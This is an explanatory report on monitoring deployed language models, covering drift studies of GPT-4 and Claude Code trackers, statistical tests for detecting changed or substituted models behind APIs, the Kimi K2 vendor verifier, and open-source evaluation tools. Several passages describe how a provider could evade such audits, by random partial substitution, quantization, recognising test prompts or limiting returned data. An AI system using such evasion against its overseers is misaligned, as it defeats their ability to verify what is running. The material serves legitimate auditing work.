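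The study's first version asked only about primes. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that its tests of primes and code measured a change in the model's habits rather than a loss of ability. The revised version uses 500 primes and 500 composite numbers (those with other divisors). In June, GPT-4 called almost every number composite, so it classified 99.8% of the composites correctly but only 2.4% of the primes. Testing either group alone would have given a misleading picture of its ability to tell them apart.

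GPT-4 had also stopped writing out its reasoning, and its average response to these questions shrank from 638 characters to four. When the prompt did not ask for steps, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. Most of the March version's advantage therefore came from working through the divisions in writing, which the June version skipped even when asked. In the revised study, Chen and colleagues identify a decline in instruction following as one common factor behind many of the changes.

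The code test counted a program as a success only if it ran exactly as returned and passed its tests, so a correct program failed if the model wrapped it in formatting marks meant for a chat window. Both models made more formatting mistakes in June.

The critics were right that these tests could not show a loss of ability. Showing one would require finding a prompt that makes the June version write out its steps, then comparing the two versions. But a company whose software still sent the old prompt, or ran the returned code directly, got worse results whatever the reason. GPT-4 did better in June, however, on questions that require combining several facts.

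Chen and colleagues also measured change directly by counting how often the two versions gave different final answers to the same question. On a task that involved counting numbers with a certain property, 67.6% of GPT-4's answers changed. Anyone repeating this should also run one version twice, because the same version can give different answers on different runs.

### MarginLab's daily tracker of Claude Code

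MarginLab, which says it is independent of AI developers, runs Claude Code every day on 50 problems from SWE-Bench-Pro, a programming benchmark. It set up the tracker in response to Anthropic's 2025 postmortem, according to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*. In late January 2026, MarginLab reported that the pass rate had fallen from a baseline of 58% to 54% over 655 runs, and called the drop statistically significant.

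MarginLab treats each run as an independent trial, so with a baseline pass rate p of 58% and n runs, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) if the baseline is exact. If the baseline comes from a sample of the same size, the margin is √2 times as wide.

| Runs | Margin with an exact baseline | Margin if the baseline comes from equally many runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (one day) | ±13.7 points | ±19.3 points |
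| 350 (one week) | ±5.2 points | ±7.3 points |
| 655 (the January result) | ±3.8 points | ±5.3 points |
| 1,400 (four weeks) | ±2.6 points | ±3.7 points |

The four-point drop is slightly larger than the 3.8-point margin but well within the 5.3-point margin, so it is significant only if MarginLab knew the baseline much more precisely than the later pass rate. If the baseline was measured during an unusually good period, a return to normal would also look like a decline.

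Repeated checks weaken the result further. The tracker tests the latest day, week and month, so even on a single visit, the chance that at least one shows a false drop or rise could be up to about 14% (1 − 0.95³). Someone who checks every day has many more chances to see one. MarginLab's later thresholds for Claude Opus 4.6 were 13.8, 4.8 and 2.3 points for 50, 350 and 1,400 runs. The last two are slightly smaller than the formula gives, even if the baseline is assumed to be exact.

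The independence assumption can also make the margins too wide. Suppose the tracker runs the same 50 problems every day, and Claude Code always solves 20 of them, never solves 12, and solves the other 18 half the time. The average is still 58%, but only the 18 uncertain problems vary, so the daily margin is 8.3 points instead of 13.7. Shared causes, such as an overloaded server, can make the margins too narrow. MarginLab could estimate the real variation from its own history, as the bank does for its control chart.

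Responding to the January report, an engineer on the Claude Code team said that Anthropic had introduced a fault in the tool's harness (the software around the model) on 26 January and rolled it back on 28 January. The engineer did not describe what the fault did. If it affected two or three days of runs, the pass rate on those days would have had to fall to between 32% and 41% to explain the whole four-point drop. With a milder fault, part of the drop would have come from chance or another cause. The reply confirms that something had changed, but a harness fault is not evidence that Anthropic had replaced the model.

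A reassuring result from the tracker can also mislead. While users were complaining about Opus 4.6 in the spring of 2026, the tracker at one point showed the status "Nominal". One cause of the complaints was the lower default reasoning effort that Anthropic had set on 4 March. If this reduced the pass rate by two points, a month of runs would have crossed the 2.3-point threshold only about 41% of the time. The chance would be smaller if the baseline included days after 4 March.

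The tracker now also records tokens, cost, running time and tool calls, which can reveal a change before the pass rate does. For example, Claude Code might solve as many problems as before but need twice as many tool calls.

### Other trackers

AI Stupid Level's *Claude Opus 5* applies the Page–Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM, to daily results in coding, reasoning and tool use. As of 13 November 2026, with 50 to 52 days of history for each suite, it had found no sustained decline. This result doesn't rule out declines too small for the test to detect.

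The tracker *Did They Nerf Claude?* tests Claude on 50 difficult science questions per run through an ordinary subscription. Its operators removed 27 runs from the history. Six had used 200 questions instead of 50, and the other 21 had hit a usage cap or partly failed on the provider's servers. Dropping incomplete runs keeps the scores comparable, but it can hide a real fault, because a customer whose request fails partway gets no useful answer. A tracker can avoid hiding such faults by publishing the failure rate alongside the scores.

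Some trackers also have a commercial interest in their results. In *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, Brown claims that Claude Code with Opus 4.7 fell significantly, from a baseline of 65% to 52%. Brown sells access to competing models through one API, and so benefits if readers want to be able to switch between models. If the lower figure comes from 50 tasks, the margin of error is 13.2 points even if the baseline is exact, so a 13-point drop is just short of significant.

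### Comparing two samples of outputs

An outsider who only wants to know whether a model's outputs have changed doesn't need to grade them. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the question as a two-sample test. One sample comes from a reference distribution P, such as the original model's answers, and the other from the API's distribution Q. The test measures how far apart they are with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

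MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are two of the reference's answers to the same prompt, and q and q′ are two of the API's. The function k, called a kernel, measures how similar two answers are, and E means the average over random draws. The formula compares how similar answers are within each sample with how similar they are between the two samples.

Suppose the kernel compares only the first words of two answers, giving 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The reference starts 70% of its answers to a question with "The" and 30% with "We", while the API starts 50% with each word. Two reference answers match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, two API answers with probability 0.50, and a reference answer and an API answer with probability 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.50. The MMD is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. If both had started 70% of their answers with "The" and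 30% with "We", the MMD would have been zero.

Gao and colleagues got the best results from a kernel that counts the positions where two answers have the same token. To check whether a measured MMD could be due to chance, an auditor can pool the two samples, split them at random many times, and recalculate the MMD for each split. If 1% of the random splits give an MMD at least as large as the measured one, the p-value is about 0.01.

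This kernel misses some differences because it compares each position separately. Suppose half of the reference's answers give a fee of 2% with a minimum of £3, and the other half give 3% with £2. If half of the API's answers give 2% with £2 and the other half give 3% with £3, each figure is as common in its position as it is in the reference's answers. The MMD is therefore zero, even though none of the API's answers matches any of the reference's.

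In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts that asked for a continuation of a Wikipedia passage, with an average of ten answers per prompt and 50 tokens per answer. They tested whether the method could detect a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in word choice) or quantization (storing a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory). At a 5% false-alarm rate, the median detection rate (power) was 77.4%. It was much lower for the mildest form of quantization, from 32 to 16 bits. After a single pass of further training on 1,000 examples, the test detected the change more than half of the time, even when those examples were code and the test prompts were not. It always detected a swap between unrelated models, but detected swaps between some Llama models only about three-quarters of the time.

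Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which an API serves a particular model) that served four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave different outputs from the weights Meta had released. With a 5% false-alarm rate, chance alone would produce one or two such findings, so most of the differences were probably real. Some endpoints were further from Meta's weights than a completely different model would have been. The test had limited power, so some of the 20 endpoints that passed may also have differed from Meta's weights.

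Each audit cost less than $1, so the bank could afford one a week. Unlike Meta, the bank's provider does not publish its model's weights, so the bank would use its own earlier samples as the reference. It would save ten answers to each of 25 prompts today and repeat the prompts every week with the same settings. If it tests at the 5% level, it should expect two or three false alarms a year.

The bank would learn very little about quality from the same 500 answers. At a failure rate of 2%, each sample of 250 contains about five failures, but detecting a rise to 3% takes about 3,800 conversations per window. The bank can therefore detect that the provider has changed something long before it can tell whether customers are worse off.

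### Tracking token probabilities

Some APIs return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to possible next tokens. These carry far more information than the tokens themselves. Suppose the probability that an answer starts with "The" rises from 0.70 to 0.71. By the formula for comparing two rates, an outsider who sees only the first words needs about 33,000 answers from each period to detect this, while one who receives the log probability sees it move from −0.357 to −0.342.

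That number also varies slightly between identical requests because of rounding on the provider's servers. If its standard deviation is 0.01, about eight requests from each period are enough. Measuring the first token's log probability also requires the model to generate only one token, so each request costs little.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* tested this approach on a benchmark of models slightly changed by further training, random noise in the weights, or pruning (removing some of the weights). The method detected changes as small as a single training step and cost a fraction as much as the two alternatives tested.

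The sensitivity of a log probability test makes it a poor measure of harm. A move to different hardware could shift the log probabilities without affecting any customer, while a fault in the harness could ruin the answers and leave the API's log probabilities unchanged. Many APIs also don't return log probabilities, and a provider can stop returning them.

### Checking for a substituted model

A provider might sell access to one model and secretly answer with a cheaper one. To detect this, an auditor needs a trusted source of the advertised model's answers. The auditor can download an open-weight model and run it. For a closed model, the auditor can compare a reseller's endpoint with the developer's own API, but outsiders can't check the developer's API the same way.

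*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a method that needs one API call per prompt. According to *DiFR* (2025), the auditor typically generates 100 answers to the same prompt with a local copy of the model, then ranks the API's answer among them by how likely its words are under the local copy. If the API serves the same model, its answer is equally likely to take any rank, so over many prompts about a tenth of its answers fall into each tenth of the ranking. A different model's answers tend to cluster in some parts of the ranking. Most of the computation runs on the auditor's own computers, and the API receives only ordinary-looking questions.

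*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines four ways providers can escape detection: quantizing the model, substituting another model for a random share of requests, recognising benchmark questions, and limiting the information the API returns. A provider can substitute at random without knowing anything about the test. If it uses the cheaper model for a tenth of requests, the difference in each output's share shrinks to a tenth of what full substitution would produce, and the MMD, a squared distance, shrinks to a hundredth. A test like the one by Gao and colleagues then needs roughly 100 times as many answers, which raises the cost of a $1 audit to about $100.

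*API-TAIL* (2026) lists legitimate differences in how providers serve the same model, including temperature, repetition penalties and default system prompts. A test that flags any departure from one reference would therefore flag honest providers too. These settings change how probable all of an endpoint's answers are under the advertised model, while partial substitution affects only some answers, so *API-TAIL* aligns the temperature and examines the least probable answers.

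One such audit takes 200 requests, less than $0.16 in API charges, and two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. The evaluation covered six substitute models and 26 honest endpoints for two open-weight models, with 143,955 responses in total. The number of requests limits what an audit can find. If a provider uses a substitute model for 5% of requests, about ten of the 200 responses will come from it. If the provider does so for 1%, there is a 13% chance that none will.

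Other methods compare something other than the full answer. *AgentProv* (2026) gives the model tasks that require choosing a tool, and applies the MMD to its choices. Suppose the advertised model, in one task, searches the documents 60% of the time, asks a question 30% of the time and hands over to a person 10% of the time, while the figures for the tested API are 45%, 40% and 15%. The MMD for that task is 0.15² + 0.10² + 0.05² = 0.035. This method could suit the bank's assistant, whose handover tool matters more than its exact wording.

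Many auditing methods assume access that customers of a hosted service don't have, according to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026). The paper proposes an audit for users who can't control the prompts or the sampling settings. The audit uses only the summaries of a model's reasoning that some services display.

### Moonshot's verifier for Kimi K2

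Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released the weights of its Kimi K2 model, and many companies now host it. Moonshot found that these services differed in accuracy, which affected both users and K2's benchmark results. It therefore published a test, described in *K2 Vendor Verifier*, of how well each host reproduces the behaviour of Moonshot's own API.

The verifier sends each host a fixed set of conversations in which the model can call tools. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the documentation for a version with 2,000 conversations (half of the original set), it reports two main metrics. Schema accuracy is the share of tool calls whose contents fit the required format. Trigger similarity is an F1 score that measures agreement with the official API on when to call a tool:

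F1 = 2 × conversations in which both call a tool / (official calls + host's calls)

In Moonshot's test of the K2 Thinking model on 15 November 2025, the official API made 1,958 tool calls and Fireworks, a hosting company, made 1,703. Every call was in the right format, so schema accuracy was the same for both. But even if every Fireworks call had matched an official one, its F1 would have been only 2 × 1,703 / (1,958 + 1,703), or 93%.

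Even an honest host will not reach 100% similarity, because the test uses a temperature of 1 and the model's decisions vary between runs. Moonshot AI lists a similarity of at least 73% for its own faster service, which made 1,984 calls. Fireworks' total fell short by 255 calls, a much larger gap than the 26 calls between Moonshot's two services, but this alone doesn't show that Fireworks' customers got worse answers.

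A host with the genuine weights can also score low because of a compatibility problem, without trying to save money. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer who ran the verifier on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, traces the low scores to incompatibility with the chat template, which converts messages and tool descriptions into the text that the model reads. The engineer recommends using a copy of Kimi K2 with an updated template.

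Moonshot has since added tests of image processing, programming and long mathematical answers to the verifier, according to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. Moonshot included long answers because short tests can hide the effects of quantization and of faults in the memory a server keeps while it generates an answer. The company also works with the developers of vLLM and similar programs to fix faults at the source, gives hosts early access to test models, and plans a continuously updated public leaderboard.

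Moonshot's own API competes with the services Moonshot tests, and Moonshot also uses it as the standard for scoring them. If the official API has a fault, a host that runs the model correctly will score worse. A host that disagrees with its score can rerun the tool-calling test because the conversations are public, but the programming test is not open source.

### When a provider recognises the test

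Publishing a test lets others check it but also lets a provider prepare for it. A host could recognise Moonshot's conversations and send them to its best servers. MarginLab's tasks come from a known benchmark, so Anthropic could in principle do the same, though there is no evidence that it has.

The bank can make its tests harder to recognise by writing prompts in the style of its customers' questions, mixing them with normal traffic, and sending them from more than one account at different times of day. It would have to keep the prompts secret at first, but could publish them a few months later, once it has replaced them.

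Averaging out random variation can cost far more than a statistical comparison of short outputs. MarginLab's developer estimated that 50 runs a day with Opus 4.5 would cost $100 to $150 at API prices, and used a $200-a-month subscription instead, although its results may not apply to customers who pay through the API. One of SWE-bench's creators suggested running 300 tasks five or ten times a day, which would reduce the daily margin of error to 2.5 points or less but cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day at API prices.

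### From a detected change to its cause

The bank can narrow down the cause of a change by running the same prompts in three ways: through its full assistant, directly through the provider's API, and on an open-weight model that it keeps unchanged on its own server. If only the assistant's results change, the cause is probably in the bank's own instructions, documents or software. If the assistant's and the API's results change but the open-weight model's do not, the provider has probably changed something. If all three change, the bank should first suspect its testing software. A similar comparison between Claude Code and the plain API in late January 2026 might have pointed to the harness, if the fault was large enough to measure.

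Once the bank detects a shift in outputs, it depends on the provider to find the cause, because new weights, quantization, an altered hidden instruction and a misrouted request can all produce the same shift. If the bank has saved the prompts, outputs, settings and times of its requests, the provider's engineers can look up which servers and versions handled them.

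## Open-source monitoring tools and what they let others verify

Suppose the bank announces that its assistant has an average groundedness score of 0.98. Outside researchers can question the assistant, but they can't confirm the figure that way, because it depends on private conversations and on how the bank's software scored them. If the bank used an open-source tool, whose code anyone can read and run, researchers can at least check how it calculates the score.

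Naveed and colleagues' review lists 60 monitoring tools, of which 22 are open source and 24 are hosted commercial services. The rest are cloud providers' services, companies' internal platforms and research prototypes. The five tools with the broadest coverage are all commercial, and each covers four of a system's five layers. An operator that wants only open-source tools will probably have to combine several.

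Langfuse and Phoenix record traces and display their steps, and can also score answers with a judge model. LangKit, Evidently, Ragas and DeepEval compute metrics. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, runs offline evaluations. The user defines the test cases, the steps the model should take and a scoring method, and Inspect logs each run so that others can examine or repeat it.

### A common format for traces

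Tools can exchange traces more easily if they use the same names for the same data. OpenTelemetry, an open project for recording what software does, publishes such names in its *Gen AI* conventions. One field records the requested model and another the model that answered, so a trace can show that a request for "gpt-4" went to "gpt-4-0613". Another field counts the input tokens that came from the provider's cache. Monitoring this count in Claude Code might have exposed the deleted reasoning early.

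The bank should record more than these conventions recommend. For each retrieved document, they recommend at least an identifier and a relevance score, but if the old and new fee tables share an identifier, the trace will not show which one the assistant used. For each metric, the conventions include fields for the name, score, label and explanation, but none for the judge model or its rubric version. The label matters because, as OpenTelemetry warns, a score of 1 can mean "relevant" in one system and "not relevant" in another.

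The conventions are also unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that they moved to a separate repository in June 2026 and had no official release as of 21 August. Wang, who writes for a company that sells related software, advises operators to pin the version they use and test it against their other tools. An unannounced change in a field name could otherwise leave a metric without data.

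### What happens when the owner changes

Open code can outlast the company that wrote it, but somebody still has to maintain it. According to Langfuse's *How did we get here?*, the company released all its product features in June 2025 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. These included evaluations with judge models, previously reserved for paying customers. The database company ClickHouse then bought Langfuse. Langfuse (2026) announced that it remained committed to open source and to letting customers run the software on their own servers, and ClickHouse said that the core features would stay under the MIT licence. Even if ClickHouse changed the licence for future versions, the bank could keep using the version it has.

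WhyLabs, which made LangKit, has stopped operating. It released its monitoring platform under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence on 23 January 2025 and kept the hosted service running for existing customers until 9 March. GeekWire reports that the founders now work at Apple. According to a European Commission notice that GeekWire quotes, Apple acquired a non-exclusive licence to the company's intellectual property and the right to hire certain employees.

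WhyLabs accepts no outside contributions to the platform and does not fix bugs that users report, though users may fix them in their own copies. Anyone building the platform also has to buy a licence for Highcharts, which draws some of its graphs.

LangKit is still available, but in late November 2026 its latest release was version 0.0.35. Enterprise DNA, an automatically compiled directory and therefore a weak source, dates LangKit's last update to 22 November 2024. A lack of updates doesn't affect a readability formula, but LangKit detects refusals, prompt injections and jailbreaks (attempts to bypass a model's safety rules) partly by comparing texts with known examples. If nobody adds new examples, LangKit will probably miss more of these texts as their wording changes.

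### Four scores for one answer

Tools can also disagree when each works as designed. The bank assistant's earlier answer about cash withdrawals made five claims. The retrieved passages supported three, contradicted the claim that card payments abroad are free, and did not mention the fifth, that withdrawals at partner banks are free.

Ragas' *Faithfulness* counts a claim as faithful only if it follows from the retrieved passages. DeepEval, from the company Confident AI, is less strict. Under an older version of its documentation, a claim is truthful if it does not contradict the passages. In a later version, DeepEval has a setting that stops ambiguous claims from counting as faithful, but it is off by default. Phoenix comes from the company Arize, whose *Faithfulness* describes an evaluator that judges the response as a whole and looks for content that the passages contradict or fail to support.

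If every tool's judge model reads the claims correctly, the results are as follows.

| Tool | What it counts | Result for the bank's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ragas | Supported claims | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| DeepEval, default setting | Claims that the passages do not contradict | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| DeepEval, ambiguous claims penalised | Claims that are neither contradicted nor ambiguous | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| Phoenix | Whole answers without unsupported or contradicted content | Unfaithful |

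The differences remain when the bank averages many answers. In the earlier example, one answer in ten had one unsupported claim out of five. If the passages don't mention that claim, Ragas gives an average score of 0.98, DeepEval's default gives 1.00, and Phoenix classifies 90% of answers as faithful. The bank could truthfully report any of these figures as its faithfulness score.

The disagreement is greatest when retrieval fails completely. If the system retrieves only passages about mortgages and the assistant invents an answer about cash fees, the passages neither support nor contradict its claims, so Ragas gives 0 and DeepEval's default gives 1. The bank should use Ragas's stricter rule because an invented fee can cost a customer money. The looser rule could suit a writing assistant that users expect to draw on general knowledge. Langfuse's *How to evaluate RAG faithfulness with LLM-as-a-judge*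 takes the strict view that an answer is unfaithful if it adds claims from the model's own knowledge, even correct ones.

Another DeepEval setting limits how many facts the judge extracts from the passages before it checks the claims. If the bank set the limit so low that the judge left out the 1% charge on card payments, no extracted fact would contradict the answer, and its score could rise from 0.80 to 1.00.

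Documentation doesn't always make clear which rule a tool uses. Confident AI describes the faithfulness metric on its commercial platform as checking how many claims the passages support, which is the stricter rule. Datadog's *Ragas Evaluations*, a guide to using Ragas with Datadog's monitoring service, describes the score as the number of contradicting statements divided by the total. Taken literally, that gives the bank's answer 1/5 = 0.20, and a higher score would be worse. If the code is open, an engineer can read the formula and the judge's instructions, then run the tool on this answer and check the score.

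### What others need to repeat a result

Reading the code may be enough to find a mistake, as when Fitch traced a fault in Codex to its public code. To recompute a published figure, an outsider also needs to know how the bank used the code.

| What to publish | How the result can change without it |
|---|---|
| Code version and all settings | One DeepEval setting changes the score above from 0.80 to 0.60 |
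| Judge model and version | A different judge may read the same claims differently |
| Judge prompts | DeepEval lets users replace its built-in prompts, so the version number alone does not identify them |
| Sampling rule | A sample of complaints contains more failures than a random one |
| Traces and human labels | Nobody can rescore missing conversations or check the correction for the judge's errors |

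The judge may be a trained classifier instead of a language model that follows a prompt. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists two ways to compute faithfulness, one of which uses a classifier from the company Vectara to detect unsupported claims.

An outsider who has all these items should still not expect an identical result. Suppose the bank's judge flagged 200 of 4,000 conversations and repeats 98% of its verdicts when run again, so that about 80 verdicts change. If changes in each direction are equally likely, 95% of reruns will flag a total within about 18 of the original, or between about 4.6% and 5.4% of conversations. A rerun that flagged 240 conversations would suggest that the judge, its instructions or the data differed.

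If the bank publishes the rule "4,000 conversations at random" but not which conversations it drew, an auditor with access to the traffic has to take a new sample. The two flagged rates can then differ by about 0.95 percentage points by chance, compared with 0.44 when the bank and the auditor use the same conversations. The bank can avoid this by recording the seed, the number its software started from to generate the random selection.

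A closed judge model is also a problem because its provider may retire it. With an open-weight judge, others can repeat the calculation years later if they save the weights and the software that runs them. The bank might use a slightly less accurate open-weight judge for the figures it publishes and a more accurate closed one to find failures.

### What open code leaves unproven

The bank could publish one version of a metric and run another. The Python Package Index, from which many developers install software, can hold a record of where a package came from and how its developer built it. WhyLabs published LangKit without one, so users cannot confirm through the index that the download matches the public code. Even with a record, outsiders could not tell whether the bank had edited its installed copy or replaced the judge's prompt.

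Reproducing a score exactly also does not make the metric valid. Anyone who ran Ragas on the same trace, which includes the outdated fee table, would probably get 0.60 again. To show that a score tracks failures, the bank also has to publish the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

Few makers of monitoring tools have published such evidence. Naveed and colleagues found 45 sources that claim production use without a formal evaluation. Of these, 42 are grey literature (material published outside academic channels), mainly tool websites. Another 24 sources report tests on datasets or in controlled studies. Nine report evaluations in live production, and eight of those are academic publications.

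The problem is especially serious for generative AI, where most claims come from vendors. Coralogix says that more than 4,000 teams use its product, and Superwise says that it monitors more than 10 billion inferences. Sentry reports that more than 600 Anthropic engineers use its product, that productivity rose by 10–15%, and that incidents were resolved 20–30% faster. Only Sentry's claims include results, and buyers cannot tell from any of these claims how many faults a tool misses or how often it raises a false alarm.

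There is little independent evidence for several of the metrics that the bank relies on. Every source in the review that covers retrieval quality or how well agents carry out tasks is grey literature. The review counts only evaluations reported in its sources, so it may miss tests that companies ran privately, and a tool can work well without published tests. Open tools make independent testing easier, because a university can run Ragas and DeepEval on the same labelled conversations and publish how often each one catches a failure.

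### Access without exposing customers

Traces contain the data that an auditor most needs and the bank is least able to publish. OpenTelemetry warns that the fields for a model's inputs and outputs are likely to hold personal data, and it lets operators decide whether to record them. If the bank records no text, it protects its customers from a leak, but nobody can check its scores later. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, ten sources report problems with privacy and data governance. The six that address them offer measures such as access controls and audit trails, but collecting prompts and answers privately remains an open problem.

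The simplest form of access is an aggregate report. The bank could publish the number of conversations sampled, the number flagged, the human labels and the judge's error rates for each slice. A reader could then repeat the Rogan–Gladen correction and notice an arithmetic error or an interval that is too narrow. To protect individuals, the bank would leave out very small groups, as Clio does with its clusters, but this can hide a fault that affects only a small group of customers.

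Aggregate figures are reliable only if the bank counted honestly. An auditor working inside the bank can check this by comparing the stored traces with the provider's invoice. Suppose each conversation makes one request, and the invoice lists 100,000 requests but the bank has stored only 97,000 traces. If 2% of the stored conversations failed and all 3,000 missing ones did too, the true failure rate would be 4.9%.

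To test whether the bank runs the published code, the auditor can also apply that code to 1,000 stored traces and compare the results with the scores recorded at the time. If the judge gives the same verdict on 98% of traces when rerun, about 20 results should differ. If 60 differ, the bank has probably used another version, prompt or setting.

To check the human labels, the auditor could reread 500 randomly chosen conversations that staff had marked as sound, which would take 25 hours at three minutes each. If none of them is a failure, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.6% of the conversations marked as sound are failures. The auditor has to choose the sample, because the bank could otherwise select the clearest conversations.

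An inside auditor is useful to the public only if they can report bad news. The bank pays the auditor, controls access to the building and may want to approve the auditor's report, as OpenAI did with METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The contract should therefore state what the auditor may publish and limit the bank's review to factual errors and confidential details.

A secure environment reduces the number of people who read private conversations. The auditor sends a program to run on the traces on the bank's servers, and only approved summaries leave. This works well for recomputing a metric or trying another judge model. However, summaries that look harmless separately can still identify someone when combined. If one query counts the failures among 1,000 customers and the next counts them among all but one of those customers, the difference reveals whether the omitted customer's conversation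 failed. The environment has to refuse such pairs of queries or add random noise to the counts, which makes small slices harder to study.

The auditor also can't tell from summaries whether an answer would have misled a customer. A practical arrangement is to run most checks in the secure environment and let one or two auditors, bound by confidentiality, read a few hundred conversations on the bank's premises. The bank can usually remove customers' names and account numbers beforehand, though an auditor checking whether the assistant revealed another person's balance may need them.

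### Legal duties to monitor

Law or government policy requires some operators to monitor their systems. Rao and colleagues cite US Office of Management and Budget memorandum M-25-21, on continuous monitoring by federal agencies. It concerns the government's own use of AI, so it would not cover the bank.

Once the rules for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act take effect, Article 72 will require providers of these systems, including companies, to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance throughout their lifetime, following a written plan. The Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. An assistant that only explains fees would normally not be high-risk, but the bank would have to reassess that if the assistant began to decide who gets a loan.

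A metric suite is an obvious way to collect such data, but Article 72 does not prescribe particular metrics, set a minimum accuracy for judge models or require the operator to publish its code and scores. Regulators would have trouble adding these details now because, as Rao and colleagues found, trusted standards are lacking. Nine sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues report the same problem, and only two address it. A provider could therefore follow its written plan and report a faithfulness score every month even if no one had checked whether the score falls when the answers get worse.
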